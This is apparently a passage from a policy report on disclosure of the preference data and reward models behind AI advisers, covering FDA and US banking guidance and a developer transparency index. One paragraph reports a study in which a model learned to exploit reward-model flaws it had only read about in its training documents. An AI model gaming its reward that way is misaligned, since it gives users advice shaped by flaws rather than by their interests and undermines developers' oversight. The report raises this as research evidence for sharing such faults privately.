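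The Food and Drug Administration explains how it applies these criteria in its non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by describing in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, what data they relied on, and what is known or missing for the individual patient. It expects adequate background information even if the software is complex or proprietary.

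One of its examples is software, trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinics, that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. It fails because clinicians can't see which information it took from the patient's record, how the cases were distributed across clinics and ethnic groups, or which variables most influenced its recommendations. In another example, software that ranks treatments for depression fails because it doesn't provide the full reports of the studies behind the ranking or show which studies best match the patient.

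Suppose an adviser for doctors ranks waiting above a brain scan for a patient with headaches, and cites a clinical guideline. The doctor can compare the guideline with the patient's symptoms, but the ranking might also partly reflect the choices of lay annotators who liked reassuring answers. The FDA's recommendation to describe the data could in principle cover those choices. However, its examples concern patient records and clinical studies, so a developer would probably satisfy the test without mentioning annotators.

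That is a reasonable limit if the doctor checks the guideline, because the doctor could then reject a bad ranking without knowing where it came from. But the FDA warns that people tend to rely too much on automated suggestions, especially when short of time, so it treats software for urgent decisions as failing the fourth criterion. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency still hasn't explained when a decision counts as urgent.

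Software that fails the test becomes a device, which the agency can regulate by, for example, reviewing it before sale. Failing doesn't by itself oblige the developer to reveal anything to clinicians. Software that makes recommendations to patients is also a device, since patients aren't health professionals, although the agency chooses not to enforce its requirements for some lower-risk functions. Device status depends on what the maker intends the software to do, so a general chatbot that people ask about headaches is harder to classify. Covington notes that the guidance remains focused on tools for professionals. The right to review therefore doesn't help the people in Bean and colleagues' study, who had trouble telling good suggestions from bad.

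### Banking: rules that leave out the adviser

From 2011, US banks followed guidance on "model risk", the danger of losing money through a faulty or misused model. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Under the new guidance, sound practice includes documentation, validation, and critical review by experts with enough independence and influence to get the model changed. Banks should also understand the design and development data of models they buy. This could lead a bank that buys an AI mortgage adviser to ask its supplier about the preference comparisons used in its training.

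But a footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI (the kind that writes text) and agentic AI (the kind that takes actions) as too new and fast-changing. The guidance therefore covers a statistical model that estimates a borrower's chance of default, but not an adviser built on a language model. It is also unenforceable, so a bank that ignores it won't face supervisory criticism for that alone. It allows for suppliers withholding proprietary code, data and methods and, unlike the medical guidance, doesn't set out what they should explain regardless of secrecy.

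Examiners asked about these systems anyway. In June 2026, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* described questions about suppliers and their subcontractors, which could include a labelling company. In October, regulators were also asking whether banks could track and audit AI agents' decisions, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

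The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, followed on 4 November with a framework for its examiners that uses the government's new term for AI, "Super Intelligence". The framework has 16 components, including data governance, suppliers, and documentation and auditability. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* explains that it creates no new requirements, but that examiners may consider whether a bank has enough records to reconstruct significant AI actions and whether suppliers tell the bank about changes.

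Even records that let a bank reconstruct what the hypothetical BankGPT did wouldn't show why it favoured a particular mortgage. The framework also suggests judging risk partly by how much authority a bank gives an AI system. For example, a simple agent that can start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts text (OCC, 2026). An adviser that recommends but never acts may therefore receive lighter controls, even though customers can lose a lot of money by following its advice.

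The National Law Review suggests that banks include audit rights, limits on training and notice of changes in their contracts. A bank could use such a contract to obtain the annotators' instructions and the reward model's version history. This is probably the most direct way for a US bank to get them at present.

### What developers publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, the most systematic survey of disclosure, scores developers on 100 indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training data was among the least transparent topics. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

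Developers' behaviour changed less than the fall in scores suggests. The researchers revised the indicators, made several stricter and added companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Scores also depend on how much effort companies put into reporting. Those that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher than those whose information the researchers had to look up. Still, some companies did stop publishing information they had previously shared. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

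One indicator covers the instructions given to data workers, which would include guidelines for comparing answers. Others cover the five largest sources of each kind of data, such as user data or data newly created by people. A developer could therefore score well without publishing any comparisons. In 2024, several companies clarified that they used no human labour to create training data. If this applies to preference labels, tracing them would lead to another model instead of to annotators.

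Releasing a model's weights doesn't guarantee openness about its data. Among developers that release weights, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, which may explain their scores, since business customers can demand answers before they buy. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models scored slightly higher than the others, mostly because they published more about topics such as usage policies.

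Developers once published more about annotators. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues reported how many contractors had trained InstructGPT and how often they agreed. A year later, OpenAI withheld the training method and dataset construction from its technical report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. In Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), Rishi Bommasani, who helps to run the index, gave OpenAI as an example of declining transparency.

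System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, focus on capabilities and safety tests. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 mentions that workers on data platforms helped improve its models by selecting preferred answers, among other tasks. To trace a piece of advice, an auditor would also need to know who these workers were, what instructions they followed and how much their choices counted.

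Open releases can provide much of this. The Allen Institute for AI published the preference data for OLMo 2 and a reward model, so Xiao and Aranguri could run their retraining experiment. No outsider could run the same experiment on ChatGPT. Nvidia has published reward models with HelpSteer2, the human-rated dataset used in the audit of ArmoRM. A later version of the dataset adds annotators' written reasons for preferring one answer.

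Even an open release can depend on a closed model. GPT-4o graded the answers in OLMo 2's preference data. An auditor can read every pair and the rubric, but can't learn from the release why GPT-4o scored the answers as it did. The auditor would need OpenAI's records to learn that.

### How much developers should have to reveal

Regulators want records mainly so that they can investigate after something goes wrong. If a bank can't establish which version of an AI adviser gave a piece of advice or who approved it, it can't easily correct the fault, find other affected customers or decide whether the supplier should pay. Nobody can reliably recreate those records afterwards. A duty to keep them also stops developers that keep none from using the savings to undercut more careful competitors.

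Developers have good reasons for not publishing everything. Comparisons cost money to collect, especially from doctors or lawyers, and a competitor could train on published ones for free. Comparisons may also contain users' questions about illness or debt, and detailed profiles of annotators can reveal their identities. Publishing a reward model would let researchers test it, but also let people search for harmful answers that it scores highly.

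Publishing a reward model's known faults carries a less obvious risk, since later models may train on the descriptions. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model that came to exploit some flaws that were only described in its training documents. Ordinary web pages would probably have a much weaker effect, but the experiment gives developers some reason to share such faults privately.

These concerns apply to some records more than others. An instruction such as "favour answers that protect the user's emergency savings" contains no personal data and is of little use to a competitor. A statement that 70% of the annotators were lay people doesn't identify anyone if the pool is large. Developers could publish both and let regulators or independent auditors inspect the comparisons and reward model in confidence. The EU already uses a similar division for general-purpose models, with a summary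 for the public and fuller documents for regulators.

A more basic objection is that documents reveal little about how an adviser behaves. Christian and colleagues found that reward models trained on identical comparisons can still differ because their base models differ. Two developers could therefore file the same description of their preference data and sell advisers that give different advice. Documentation also takes time that staff could spend testing the adviser with users, and a regulator who checks only whether the documents are complete may approve a bad product.

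This is a good argument for requiring tests of the adviser's behaviour as well, rather than treating paperwork as proof of safety, but it does little to justify keeping no records. Christian and colleagues could attribute the differences to the base models only because they knew that the comparisons and settings were the same. An investigator comparing two commercial advisers would need both developers' records to know whether the same was true.
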